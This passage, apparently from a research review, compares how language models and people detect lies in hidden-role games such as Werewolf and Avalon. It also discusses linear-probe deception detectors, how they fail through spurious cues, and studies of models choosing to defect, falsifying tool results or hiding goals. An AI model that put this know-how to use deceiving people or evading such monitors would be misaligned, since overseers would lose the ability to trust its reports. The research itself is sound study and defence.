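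About 72% of the judgments concerned statements labeled deceptive, so a listener who always answered "deceptive" would have been right about 72% of the time, well above the reported 52%. If a listener had flagged statements at random, about 72% of the flags would have been right. Still, the listeners were more suspicious of a deceptive statement than of an honest one 55–58% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

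Listeners flagged 58% of omissions and 51% of statements the speaker considered truthful, but only 40% of fabrications and 36% of distortions. Agarwal and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in their discussion, where omissions go unnoticed and fabrications are noticed. There were only 28 fabrications, so the exact figure for them means little. Still, the recorded rates are what we would expect if listeners distrust guarded speech and believe confident speech, whether or not it's true.

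Suspicion scores for the Seer support the same conclusion. They averaged 57% before the Seer revealed any results and 49% afterwards. A listener who considered why a Seer has to hide would make some allowance for a cagey player, but these listeners seem to have treated caginess as a sign of guilt. Of everything in WOLF, this comes closest to showing cue reading, although suspicion may also have fallen because the Seer's results cleared up real doubts.

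### Secret Hitler and the obvious fascist

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared language models with rule-based programs and with people in Secret Hitler. One benchmark was how often they voted as expert players did on proposed governments. The rule-based programs matched the experts' votes 86.7% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B matched them 59.7%.

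Agreeing with experts doesn't guarantee being right, and random yes-or-no votes would match theirs half the time. But the rule-based players scored high, and a program with fixed rules presumably can't detect hesitation or judge an excuse, so most expert votes must be predictable from the state of the game. Llama had that information as well as the conversation, but used it much less effectively.

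As fascists, the models often gave away secret information and couldn't keep up a deception, and their games were about 40% shorter than human ones. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them a memory didn't help, and it lowered win rates in fascist roles by up to 23.2%. A liberal team that wins such a game may have needed neither strategic inference nor cue reading, since a fascist may have told them who Hitler is.

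### Training a model to infer roles

Reinforcement fine-tuning offers a different kind of evidence. A model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so researchers can train one skill at a time by choosing what to score. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this with small open models in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*.

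They first scored only the result of the game, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while fixed models played the other seats. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25. Secret Hitler went best, finishing at 0.63. A win or loss gives the model little to learn from, since one player's good judgment may not change the outcome and the team may win despite a bad guess.

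When Zhang and colleagues scored role inference instead, every model with a finished result improved. The models read part of a game, including the talk, votes and results so far, and had to say which side each player was on.

| Model | Avalon, early in training | Avalon, late | Werewolf, early | Werewolf, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 78% | 46% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 71% | 47% | 65% |
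| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 70% | 33% | 44% |
| GLM-4-9B | 58% | 69% | 29% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-7B | no final result | no final result | 29% | 38% |

Some of the Avalon gains may be modest. Most players in Avalon are good, so a model that called everyone good would be right about 60% of the time with five players and 67% with six. Three of the four models finished only slightly above those rates. The Werewolf gains are more convincing. When the researchers repeated one of those runs with four random seeds, the score rose by 15 to 36 points each time.

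Avalon's Assassin improved when training rewarded only wins, probably because winning in this role depends largely on a single inference about which player is Merlin. The trained Assassin also learned to say very little before making that guess. Results for the other three roles that Zhang and colleagues tested this way stayed noisy.

### Which skill did the training improve?

The skill could have been either strategic inference or behavioral cue reading. A model that learns to spot evil players in a transcript may be learning that they defend each other's teams or that they use certain phrases, and it receives the same reward either way.

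Training helped most late in the game. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B got worse as an Avalon game went on, scoring 58% after the first mission and 41% after the third. Training raised these scores to 71% and 80%. In Werewolf, training raised the first-day score from 0.42 to 0.53 and the third-day score from 0.34 to 0.75. Later in a game there are more votes, mission results and eliminations to use, so the larger gains fit a model that has learned to use the public record. But there is also much more talk by then, so this is weak evidence on its own.

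Even if the model learned from votes, it learned from labeled examples, as GRAIL's neural network did, rather than by reasoning from an evil player's goals. Zhang and colleagues could find out more by hiding the dialogue from a trained model, then hiding the votes, and seeing which omission lowers its performance. They could also change the players' goals, as Mittal did by adding a Jester, and see whether the trained model adapts without new examples.

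Another experiment trained a whole team at once, rewarding it for inferring roles and for influencing the group's decisions. In six-player Werewolf, the team's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%, and its role-inference score rose from about 0.05 to 0.70. A win rate that high also suggests the opponents were predictable. Because one model controlled everyone on the trained side, its players may have learned to recognize each other, which would make the remaining players easy to identify. Playing the team against unfamiliar models would be a fairer test.

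Wins can also rise through persuasion. Zhang and colleagues trained models to speak for or against a proposed Avalon team, and by the end the vote went the intended way 11 to 21 percentage points more often. The other players voted once without hearing the trained model and once after hearing it. This comparison, which the deceptive efficacy measure in AmongUs-X lacks, separates the speaker's effect from what would have happened anyway.

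In Werewolf, a persuasive player can hurt the good side by turning the village against the wrong person. Prompting an untrained Qwen3-4B only to plan its influence on others lowered its win rate on the good side from 21% to 12%. Prompting it to keep track of its beliefs as well raised the rate to 34%.

### Does the training carry over to human games?

Saad and colleagues ran the best test of what such training teaches. They trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of their generated Avalon games and tested it on the other 25. One version learned to write out its reasoning about each player. Another also learned to name the assigned tactic behind each statement, such as "strategic fabrication". Naming tactics is close to pure cue reading, and the cues in these games are reliable by design.

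The version that learned tactics did best on the 25 generated games, naming the exact evil pair in 18. The version without tactics averaged 16, and the untrained model given the same instructions scored 12. The top score of 18 matches Claude Opus 5.5 and beats GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models with published results on this task.

The order changed on 20 games played by people. The version with tactics identified the evil pair in 7 games, and the version without them averaged 8, as did the untrained model when told to reason about each player. With so few games, a difference of one or two means nothing. Training did improve the guesses made round by round (F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.60 for the version without tactics), so some of what the models had learned was useful, but most of the advantage on the final verdict disappeared once the players were no longer following a script. An 8-billion-parameter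 model had matched Opus 5.5 after studying hundreds of games from the same source, while Opus 5.5 had no such preparation, so their equal scores probably don't reflect equal skill.

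## How do human players compare?

Psychologists have tested people's ability to catch liars for decades, usually by showing them strangers who are either lying or telling the truth. People are bad at it. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

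An average judge therefore accuses 47% of liars and 39% of honest people, so an accusation is only 1.2 times as likely if the person is lying. Suppose Mina gives Oskar a 20% chance of being the werewolf, and then judges by instinct that he is lying. If werewolves always lie and villagers never do, she should raise that chance to about 23%. The made-up numbers in her game assumed a stronger cue, with nervousness twice as common among werewolves.

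Accuracy also depends on how many of the statements are true. The communication researcher Timothy Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes a formula he developed with Hee Sun Park. With Bond and DePaulo's figures it becomes

$$\text{accuracy}=0.61\,h+0.47\,(1-h)$$

where $h$ is the share of honest statements. Most experiments use half lies and half truths, which gives 54%. In a seven-player game with two werewolves, a villager who judged the other six players this well would be right 56% of the time, but one who simply believed everybody would be right 67% of the time. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data with the usual half-and-half mix in mind.

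### Why people miss lies

People might be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars show few signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests both explanations by combining earlier studies. It finds that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying (r = 0.59), which would count against Oskar when he trips over his sentences.

DePaulo and colleagues found in a 2003 review that most signs of lying were weak or absent. Some studies have reported strong cues, but *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that publication bias and small studies may have greatly exaggerated their strength.

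Levine thinks that how honest most people seem is unrelated to whether they are telling the truth, and that judges beat chance only because a few liars are transparent. Roughly 13% of liars would have to be transparent to produce Bond and DePaulo's figures, assuming that judges always catch transparent liars and accuse everyone else 39% of the time. At that rate, a Werewolf player who reads cues would reliably catch about one werewolf in eight and learn nothing from the behavior of the rest.

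Bond and DePaulo also found that people judge lies better when they can hear them than when they can only see them, so vocal cues may be more useful in these games than facial ones. They found that people look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them, and an innocent villager facing elimination has good reason to want that.

According to Levine, merely seeing someone answer questions makes observers more likely to believe that person without making their judgments more accurate, although well-chosen questions can improve accuracy. He adds that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies later, through a confession or other evidence. Werewolf players get similar evidence when a dead player's card reveals their role.

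### Judging by motive and context

Some of this research is closer to strategic inference. In 2010, Levine, Rachel Kim and Pete Blair had people judge true and false confessions and denials, to test whether judges rely on the motives they imagine a speaker has. Judges tended to believe confessions, even false ones. This makes sense if nobody wants to look guilty, but anyone who does can fool the judge. A Jester exploits the same assumption, so people who reason about motives may still fall for one unless they remember that the game has given somebody a reason to look guilty.

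In the same year, Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw ran ten studies of context, in which some judges received useful background information about the situation discussed in an interview. Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), a summary by a company that teaches interrogation, quotes their main argument that nonverbal signs can't explain why the informed judges did better than chance. In all but one of the studies, only the background information differed between conditions.

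Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) reports Levine's figure of up to 75% accuracy when judges have useful context. In a 2001 study it describes, college students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. The table uses these figures to calculate how much weight Mina should give an accusation. Its last two rows assume that judges are equally accurate on lies and truths.

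| Basis of the judgment | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of "he is lying" | Mina's suspicion, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special information | 54% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Familiar subject | 69% | 2.2 | 36% |
| Useful context, best case | 75% | 3.0 | 43% |

Knowing the situation seems to help much more than watching the speaker. But context includes facts as well as motives, so a student who knows the campus may recognize a false statement, as Mina did with Oskar's engine-room alibi, without thinking about what the speaker wants. The experimenters also chose background information they expected to be useful, while a Werewolf player has to work out which past votes matter.

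Context can bias people too. In *Beyond 50%* (O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues, 2024), adults judged whether children were lying in interviews. Background on the event and on possible coaching improved their accuracy, but specific details about the coaching made them too ready to see lies. When 100 participants received simpler information, that bias disappeared, and accuracy was slightly lower but still well above chance. Telling villagers that werewolves often pose as the Seer might similarly make them doubt the real one.

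The psychologist Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account would explain why people use context. It holds that people rely on a speaker's behavior when it is informative and otherwise fall back on context, including how common lying is in that situation. Mina's formula also falls back on context when a speaker's manner is uninformative. Levine's theory is that people presume honesty by default until something makes them suspicious. Werewolf is a poor test between the two accounts, because players know from the rules that somebody is lying. That knowledge should both end the presumption of honesty and raise the rate of lying that players expect.

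### What players say they rely on

*What Data do Players Rely on in Social Deduction Games?* (Wiseman and Lewis, 2019) studies a game with no hidden roles. Players sit in two rows at a long table, talk for a minute with the person opposite, and then secretly choose to cooperate or betray. A betrayal pays off unless both players betray, and scores determine the seating for the next round. Thirty-three people played four games, and an app asked them to explain each choice before it revealed the results.

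Players based 23.3% of their decisions on the conversation they had just had, 8.1% on earlier events in the game, 4.4% on knowledge from outside the game, and 3.4% on how an opponent had moved along the table. They based only 2.3% on facts the app supplied, such as how often an opponent had betrayed others. Wiseman and Lewis conclude that players often overlook facts in favor of social information.

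The gap is smaller than it looks. The app gave facts to only half the players for half the game, so facts were available for roughly a quarter of decisions. Players used them in about 9% of those decisions. Some of the facts were about neighboring players' scores, which were irrelevant to whether to trust the opponent.

Relying on conversation isn't necessarily cue reading either. One player cooperated because the opponent had promised to, and another because "Neither of us want negative points", which is a reason about payoffs. Wiseman and Lewis sorted the explanations by where the information came from, which doesn't show how the player reasoned from it.

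On average, players correctly predicted the opponent's move 72% of the time. That seems worthless at first, because opponents cooperated 71% of the time and a player who always expected cooperation would have done almost as well. But the players expected cooperation only 61% of the time. The three averages together imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Opponent cooperated | Opponent betrayed |
|---|---|---|
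| Player expected cooperation | 52% | 9% |
| Player expected betrayal | 19% | 20% |

Players foresaw about 69% of betrayals and wrongly expected betrayal from 27% of cooperators, a likelihood ratio of 2.6. This is far better than the 1.2 for ordinary lie detection, and the players erred by being too suspicious rather than too trusting. But some pairs arranged betrayals in advance. Sometimes they agreed that one would betray the other to keep a third player lower in the rankings, and at least one pair at the bottom agreed to lose as many points as possible. Players could predict these betrayals without detecting a lie.

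### How often players find the hidden role

In the recorded Mafia games that Yoo and Kim gave to GPT-4, human bystanders had only a short typed chat to go on, and they voted for a mafioso about 30% of the time. At the start of these games, a bystander who picked another player at random would be right a little under a quarter of the time. These odds change as players die, so the comparison is rough, but the bystanders did at best modestly better than guessing.

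For *InMind*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 30 six-player games of Avalon, played by experienced players in Mandarin over voice chat. The evil side got to name Merlin in 22 of the games and was right 41% of the time. Li and colleagues cite this as a sign of how hard it is to infer roles, but chance is 25%, because evil players know each other and so have only four candidates. Random guessing would get at least nine of the 22 right about 7% of the time.

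The evil players may also have had an easier choice. In these games, someone often claims publicly to be Percival. If the evil side believes the claim, only three candidates remain, and a random guess would be right a third of the time. Seven of the 22 attempts also came early, before the good side had won, and evil players presumably risk that only when they feel confident.

These two sets of games can't show whether voice or experience helps, because finding Merlin, who is on the honest side, is a different task from finding a mafioso.

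### Guessing what another player intends

*InterIntent* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models on the same written material. GPT-3.5 played 40 five-player games of Avalon, and GPT-4 played five. Before speaking, each agent chose two or three intentions from a list, such as raising doubts about someone from a failed mission. After the games, the two models and three master's students tried to identify those intentions. The next table gives their F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

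| Who guessed | Games played by GPT-3.5 | Games played by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| Students | 61.3 | 65.2 |

In the paper's headline result, models trailed humans by 20%. GPT-4 trailed by 16 points on one set of games and 18 on the other. The students' scores stayed about the same from round to round, which suggests that they relied mainly on the latest statement rather than the history of the game.

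When summarizing intentions with access to the speaker's private thoughts, GPT-4 scored 83.8 on its own games and the students scored 83.3. So GPT-4 could recognize an intention that someone had spelled out, but fell behind the students when it had to infer one from another player's speech.

Even a perfect listener would get some answers wrong, because agents didn't always do what they had planned. For example, an agent might mean to raise doubts about someone and then talk about something else. Human raters judged that GPT-3.5 had carried out its intentions well in only 47.5% of its speeches, and GPT-4 in 64.8%. The students answered 300 questions, while the models answered more than 2,400, so their scores may not cover the same examples.

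Guessing intentions isn't the same as guessing roles, since good and evil players can both want to cast doubt on somebody. The GPT-4 version also dates from November 2023, so we can't infer from this gap how Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would do against the same students.

### Following one person's reasoning

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether models could follow how a particular person thinks. They recruited 73 experienced players and picked one at random as their subject. This person played in 25 of the 30 games and watched the other five, writing down suspicions and plans after each round and a short reflection after each game.

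These notes show strategic inference. In one game, Player 3 voted against a team that included the subject, who was the Assassin, and then proposed a team of only good players. The subject suspected that Player 3 was Merlin, because Merlin would know whom to leave out. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues give examples of notes that read more like cue reading, such as a remark that another player seemed overly eager.

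We can't tell from the notes how much of each skill the subject used, because three experts helped with them. Under their manual, the experts were to preserve the subject's own reasoning but ask for reasons when a judgment was vague. In one of the manual's examples, a bare statement that Player 1 looks evil becomes an argument about Player 1's contradictory claims. Some of the reasoning in the notes could therefore have been added later to a judgment that began as a hunch.

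Eleven models then had to apply what they had learned about the subject. In one test, they filled in names hidden from the subject's notes, round by round. DeepSeek-R1 got 50.3% right, GPT-4o 44.0% and Qwen2.5-7B 25.4%. Including the previous round's notes changed no model's score by more than 3.5 points and slightly lowered the scores of seven. The models did not seem to use how the subject's suspicions had developed.

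Another test hid the names in the reflections written after the games. Models did well when they could also see the round-by-round notes, but their accuracy fell sharply without the notes. Three human experts stayed accurate either way. This is a direct human advantage on the same material, but the paper does not specify whether these were the experts who had sat with the subject during the games, in which case their accuracy would partly reflect memory.

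The models also had to infer every player's role from the subject's position. They did better with the subject's notes than without them, even though they knew the subject's role in both conditions. The subject had evidently worked out something useful that the models did not get from the game record alone. Some of it may have come from hearing the other players, but the transcripts preserved pauses and hesitations, so the models had some information about how people spoke.

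### One person among seven models

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (August 2026) put people and models in the same games of Werewolf. It first used a 70-item questionnaire to score each model from 0 (accommodating) to 100 (assertive). All twelve models scored between 86.0 and 94.6, so even those labeled compliant gave mostly assertive answers. In games between models, those nearer the compliant end identified roles correctly 44–53% of the time, compared with 35–42% for the more persuasive ones. Listening to others may help a player find werewolves, but the models also differed in general ability, which could explain the difference.

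People scored lower on the questionnaire than the models and varied more. The researchers recruited 20 people and kept the 12 who finished the questionnaire in a reasonable time and scored at least 35, which removed anyone who was very accommodating. In each of 20 games, one of these people then joined seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

With a human on the good side, good won 7 of 10 games, compared with 18 of 20 in the matching games without people. With a human werewolf, the werewolves won 8 of 10, compared with 9 of 20 without people. Neither difference is statistically significant (p is about 0.12 for the werewolves and larger for the good side), and seven of the eight players in each game with a human were models, so these results are not enough to conclude that people lie better than they detect lies.

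The study doesn't report how often the human players identified roles, and a sample game shows why wins can't be used to measure this instead. The human was a villager and spoke sixth. By then the Seer had said that information from the night pointed to Player 8, and two others had asked Player 8 to explain. The human agreed, six of the eight players voted for Player 8, and Player 8 was a werewolf. Following the group was sensible here, but it required little strategic inference and no cue reading.

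### Which comparisons are fair?

People and models rarely had the same information, even when they did the same task.

| Comparison | What people had | What models had |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a mafioso (Yoo and Kim) | The chat as it happened, while playing | A full transcript to read at leisure |
| Voting on Avalon teams (Rahimirad and colleagues) | Live chat and rules they had just learned | The same chat, plus a network trained on about 100,000 games |
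| Recovering intentions (Liu and colleagues) | Written games | Written games |
| Filling in names in reflections (Li and colleagues) | The written game and long experience of Avalon | The written game |

The comparison by Liu and colleagues is the fairest, because nobody had seen a face or heard a voice, and everybody could reread the text. It also favored people most clearly, but the models it tested are now three years old. Of the two comparisons that favored the machine, Rahimirad and colleagues' is fairer, although the people were beginners. Yoo and Kim's bystanders had to remember what others had said and decide on a vote within minutes while defending themselves.

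The video studies don't settle the matter either. Programs used the faces and voices that players had seen and heard in the recorded Resistance games, but the programs' accuracy doesn't measure how well the players used those cues.

Mittal's Jester games and Yang and colleagues' accusation test used only models as players and judges, so neither has a human benchmark. We can't say whether people would also vote for the Jester, thinking it was a werewolf, or whether they would be better than the small open models at discounting an accusation from someone they distrust.

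The accusation test would be easy to give to people. They could read the same games as the models and rate them in the same way, so both would judge from identical text, without hearing anyone's voice. A Jester experiment would need live groups, ideally playing once by typing and once face to face. If people spared the Jester when typing but voted the Jester out when they could see the performance, they would have the strategic skill but let the behavioral cue override it.

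## What can these games show about detecting deception elsewhere?

A villager in Werewolf knows that some players are lying, how many there are and what they gain by it. Someone wondering whether a colleague, a seller or an AI agent is lying usually knows none of this. The table lists five things the games provide and what changes without them.

| What the game supplies | How it helps | What changes without it |
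|---|---|---|
| Known truth | Revealed cards let players reread old votes (strategic inference) and learn whose nervousness meant guilt (cue reading) | Mistaken suspicions go uncorrected, and researchers can't be sure how to score a judgment |
| A known number of deceivers | Both skills start from the right odds, and clearing one player casts suspicion on the rest | Perhaps nobody is lying, or nearly everybody is |
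| Public payoffs | Strategic inference can start from what each role wants | The judge first has to work out the speaker's motive |
| Permission to lie | Strategic inference is simpler, because getting caught is the only cost of a lie | Conscience, reputation and the law keep many people honest who would gain from lying |
| Repeated rounds | Votes accumulate for strategic inference, and cue readers can compare players with their earlier selves | The judge may have only one statement to go on |

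Cues learned in a game may be less useful elsewhere because players are allowed to lie. A werewolf who gets caught loses only the game, so they have less reason to be nervous than a fraudster and may behave differently. Language models already have trouble taking such stakes into account. When they judged sponsored YouTube segments, they hardly allowed for the speakers' motives.

### The same detector at two base rates

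Suppose a detector catches 80% of deceivers and wrongly flags 20% of honest people. That is far better than people do when judging strangers. If a share $r$ of the people it judges are deceivers, the chance that a flagged person is one is

$$P(\text{deceiver}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.8\,r}{0.8\,r+0.2\,(1-r)}$$

| Out of 1,000 people | 3 in 10 deceive | 1 in 100 deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Deceivers | 300 | 10 |
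| Deceivers flagged | 240 | 8 |
| Honest people flagged | 140 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 63% | 4% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. When one person in 100 deceives, it would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of honest people, while still catching 80% of deceivers, for 63% of its flags to be correct.

Few detectors come close to that. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests AI agents that use tools under pressure. One detector of falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 2% it caught only 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If one run in 100 contained a falsification, about 22% of the detector's flags would be correct at the first setting and 16% at the second. The stricter setting does worse because it reduces correct detections more than false alarms. The 22% and 16% are probably too high, since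 the false-alarm rates are per turn and a run has many turns.

Repeated rounds can make up for a low base rate if the detector's errors are independent. With the 80/20 detector, a second flag on the same person would then raise the probability from 4% to 14%, and a third to 39%. But a cue-based detector will flag someone who always sounds nervous every time, so its errors won't be independent.

Strategic inference can help by narrowing down the suspects. Suppose one person in a hundred is a deceiver, and all the deceivers are among the one in ten people who would gain from lying. Then one person in ten in that group is a deceiver, and a single flag there is right 31% of the time.

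### One game in ten settings

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, tried to get closer to real life by placing one hidden-role game in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital, parenting and insurance. (Their abstract also mentions loan underwriting, but their list of settings has only finance and insurance.)

Before each of three missions, five players secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors, and the defectors learn what everyone else chose. Players then pass around a shared hand of cards, and each plays one. Everyone sees the shuffled cards afterwards, but not who played which. Players talk, vote on whether to continue, and can accuse someone of defecting at the end. Defectors score by playing harmful cards without getting caught. Even five cooperators playing perfectly would produce three harmful cards in about 9% of missions, so a defector can plausibly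 blame a bad draw.

Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often each chose to defect, on average and in four of the settings. The last column is each model's TrueSkill rating, which starts at 25.

| Model | All ten settings | Fantasy | Parenting | Finance | Insurance | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 11% | 16% | 5% | 33% | 0% | 25.9 |
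| GPT-4o | 12% | 29% | 11% | 10% | 1% | 29.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 57% | 12% | 61% | 3% | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 88% | 25% | 17% | 5% | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 24% | 20% | 11% | 58% | 3% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 43% | 11% | 43% | 28% | 25.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 8% | 17% | 69% | 24% | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 28% | 46% | 15% | 34% | 20% | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 31% | 43% | 26% | 52% | 11% | 25.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 15% | 81% | 85% | 0% | 21.7 |
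| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 87% | 78% | 87% | 77% | 21.8 |
| Average of the twelve | 28% | 40% | 24% | 46% | 14% | |

The setting changed what most models chose, but realistic settings didn't always make them more honest. On average, the models defected more in finance than in the fantasy quest. Gemma 3 27B never defected in insurance but defected 85% of the time in finance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash defected about equally often in every setting.

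Olson and colleagues measured skill at deceiving by how often a defector outscored the cooperators. The rates ran from roughly 20% to 45%, and Claude's was the highest. They measured detection by scoring cooperators' accusations. With one defector among the other four players, naming the right player earns 4 points, naming the wrong one loses 1.25, and naming nobody earns 0.5. The models averaged between about 1.1 and 1.7, with Gemini at the top. If every game had one defector and every cooperator accused somebody, the models would have named the right player 45% to 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The number of defectors varied, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

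Models that were better at accusing also tended to be better at deceiving, and Olson and colleagues conclude that the two abilities develop together. But the evidence for the two leading models, Claude and Gemini, is limited. Claude rarely defected, and about nine in ten of its defections came from the fantasy setting and a criminal one, so the games provide almost no data on how well it deceives in a hospital or a family. Gemini seldom cooperated, so it had fewer chances than the others to make accusations that counted.

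The main results give separate figures for each setting only for the choice of role, so they don't show whether a model that finds defectors on a fantasy quest also finds them in a hospital. Because the rules are the same in every setting, comparing accusation scores between settings would be an easy way to find out. That comparison still wouldn't separate strategic inference from cue reading, since an accuser can use both the cards and the conversation.

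### A detector trained on Avalon

Saad and colleagues built AVCORP, a collection of generated Avalon games, to train detectors. It pairs what players say with reasoning about why they say it. Of its 5,000 statements, 4,000 carry one of 37 tactic labels. The labels form a grid based on how a statement relates to the truth (open, selective, careless or false) and what the speaker is trying to do (cooperate, protect themselves, exploit the situation or harm others).

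The other 1,000 statements come from a good player called the Investigator, who writes a reasoning trace after each round. In it, the Investigator explains the evidence about every other player, first assuming the player is good and then assuming they are evil. The Investigator also gives a level of suspicion and says what the player probably believes. For strong suspects, the trace includes what the player wants the Investigator to believe, which is the kind of judgment strategic inference requires.

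Training helped much less on human games than on generated ones, and so did a change to the training rewards. When Saad and colleagues trained a model on the reasoning traces with their first set of rewards, it named the exact evil pair in 33% of the generated test games. They then revised the rewards to check more of the reasoning against the true roles, and the figure rose to 64%. On the 20 human games, the same change raised it from 30% to 40%, which only matched the untrained model's score.

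All of these tests used Avalon, although the human games had a sixth player and special roles such as Merlin, so the detector had to handle somewhat different rules. Saad and colleagues say they haven't tested it outside the game, and that tests of deception in areas such as healthcare would need a new format because those areas have no hidden roles. The training examples always end by naming exactly two evil players. A detector that has learned to always name two could do badly where the number of deceivers is unknown and may be zero.

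### Detectors that read internal activity

Some detectors look inside the model that is speaking. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest detector of this kind, a *linear probe*, computes

$$s=w\cdot h+b$$

where $h$ is a list of activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. Researchers train the weights on labeled examples so that $s$ is high when the model is lying.

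A player like Mina has to infer Oskar's role from his votes and manner, while a probe reads a model's internal activations. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one is lying. Its detector told the two sets of denials apart almost perfectly, although the transcripts had the same structure and gave a reader no way to tell which denials were false.

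Unlike a player, who tries to work out the speaker's role, this probe looks for statements that the speaker believes are false. A good detector of this kind should ignore an honest crewmate's mistaken alibi, and it isn't designed to catch an impostor who misleads the others with vague or true statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers sometimes describe their probes as deception detectors when they have trained them to detect lies.

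There is some evidence that probes trained outside games also work in them. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on a model's answers to simple questions that began by telling it to pretend to be honest or dishonest. According to their post *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception*, these probes worked very well on Among Us.

The evidence that detectors trained on games work elsewhere is weaker. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their detectors on 163,016 examples from 28 sources, including 6,464 from Among Us and 6,692 from Werewolf. Each game contributed equal numbers of true and false statements from both sides, which stops a detector from succeeding just by recognizing impostors or werewolves. The detectors then worked on other kinds of deception, such as AI agents secretly pursuing a second task. But Among Us and Werewolf made up only 8% of the training data, so the result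 can't show that learning from game lies helped.

Another of their experiments suggests that no single source was essential. The researchers varied the number of training sources while keeping the amount of data fixed. With 15,000 examples or more, the number of sources changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015. They chose the sources at random, though, so this is weak evidence about the games in particular. A direct test would be to train one detector only on game lies and another on the same amount of other material, then try both on deception outside games.

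Such a test could easily fail, because probes often learn something that merely accompanies lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography worked perfectly on lies about science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognize the prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one unusual kind of lie scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. That is well below chance, meaning the probe tended to rate true statements as more likely to be lies than false ones. A probe trained on all the kinds of lie together worked well on each of them. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes earlier probes that reversed in this way when something associated with lying became associated with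 honesty.

Detection also depends on whether the model was told to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a probe scored 0.90 to 1.00 (chance is 0.5) at separating truthful answers from lies the model had been instructed to tell, but 0.53 to 0.72 on lies the model told without instruction. Lies in games fall between these two kinds, since a werewolf's instructions may not ask it to lie but give it a goal that is hard to reach without lying.

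### Does a lie in a game count?

Supporters of these games value the control they give over incentives. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* calls Among Us an ideal setting because the rules give each role an explicit goal that conflicts with the other side's. The players also interact, so an impostor has to answer questions and keep a story straight while others grow suspicious, which a test with a single question can't reproduce. And researchers can score every accusation against the true roles.

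The main objection is that the model may only be playing a part. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish learned reactions from tactical deception, which means acting in order to affect what someone else believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, whereas a poker player who bluffs is thinking about what an opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is trying to make anyone believe something false or just following instructions.

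Golechha and Garriga-Alonso reply that most other tests force a persona on the model or pressure it to lie, while they explain the game and let the model choose its methods. Olson and colleagues go further in LieCraft by letting models choose their side. A critic could answer that an impostor still has an assigned part, and that LieCraft's hospital scenario still has cards, missions and points. Olson and colleagues themselves warn about what game scholars call the "magic circle", a space where players suspend ordinary social rules.

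The poker example suggests that a lie told in a game can still count as deception if it depends on what the listener believes. Researchers can test for this by changing the scene slightly, as Smith and colleagues recommend. For instance, they could tell a model playing a werewolf that Mina already knows its alibi is false. A model that tracks her beliefs should change its story, while one reciting typical werewolf lines may not.

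The objection is also more serious for probes than for studies of players' inference. Villagers who believe a scripted lie vote for the wrong person just as they would if the liar had sincerely tried to deceive them, so the game still tests how well they reason. But a model might process a scripted lie differently from one it tells for its own purposes, so a probe trained only on scripted lies could miss the other kind.

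Olson and colleagues also point out that strategy guides for popular games are all over the internet, so a model may repeat advice from its training data instead of working out what a player wants. To address this, they designed a new game, while Mittal changed the payoffs. Neither approach removes the problem completely, since a new game with secret traitors still resembles the old ones.

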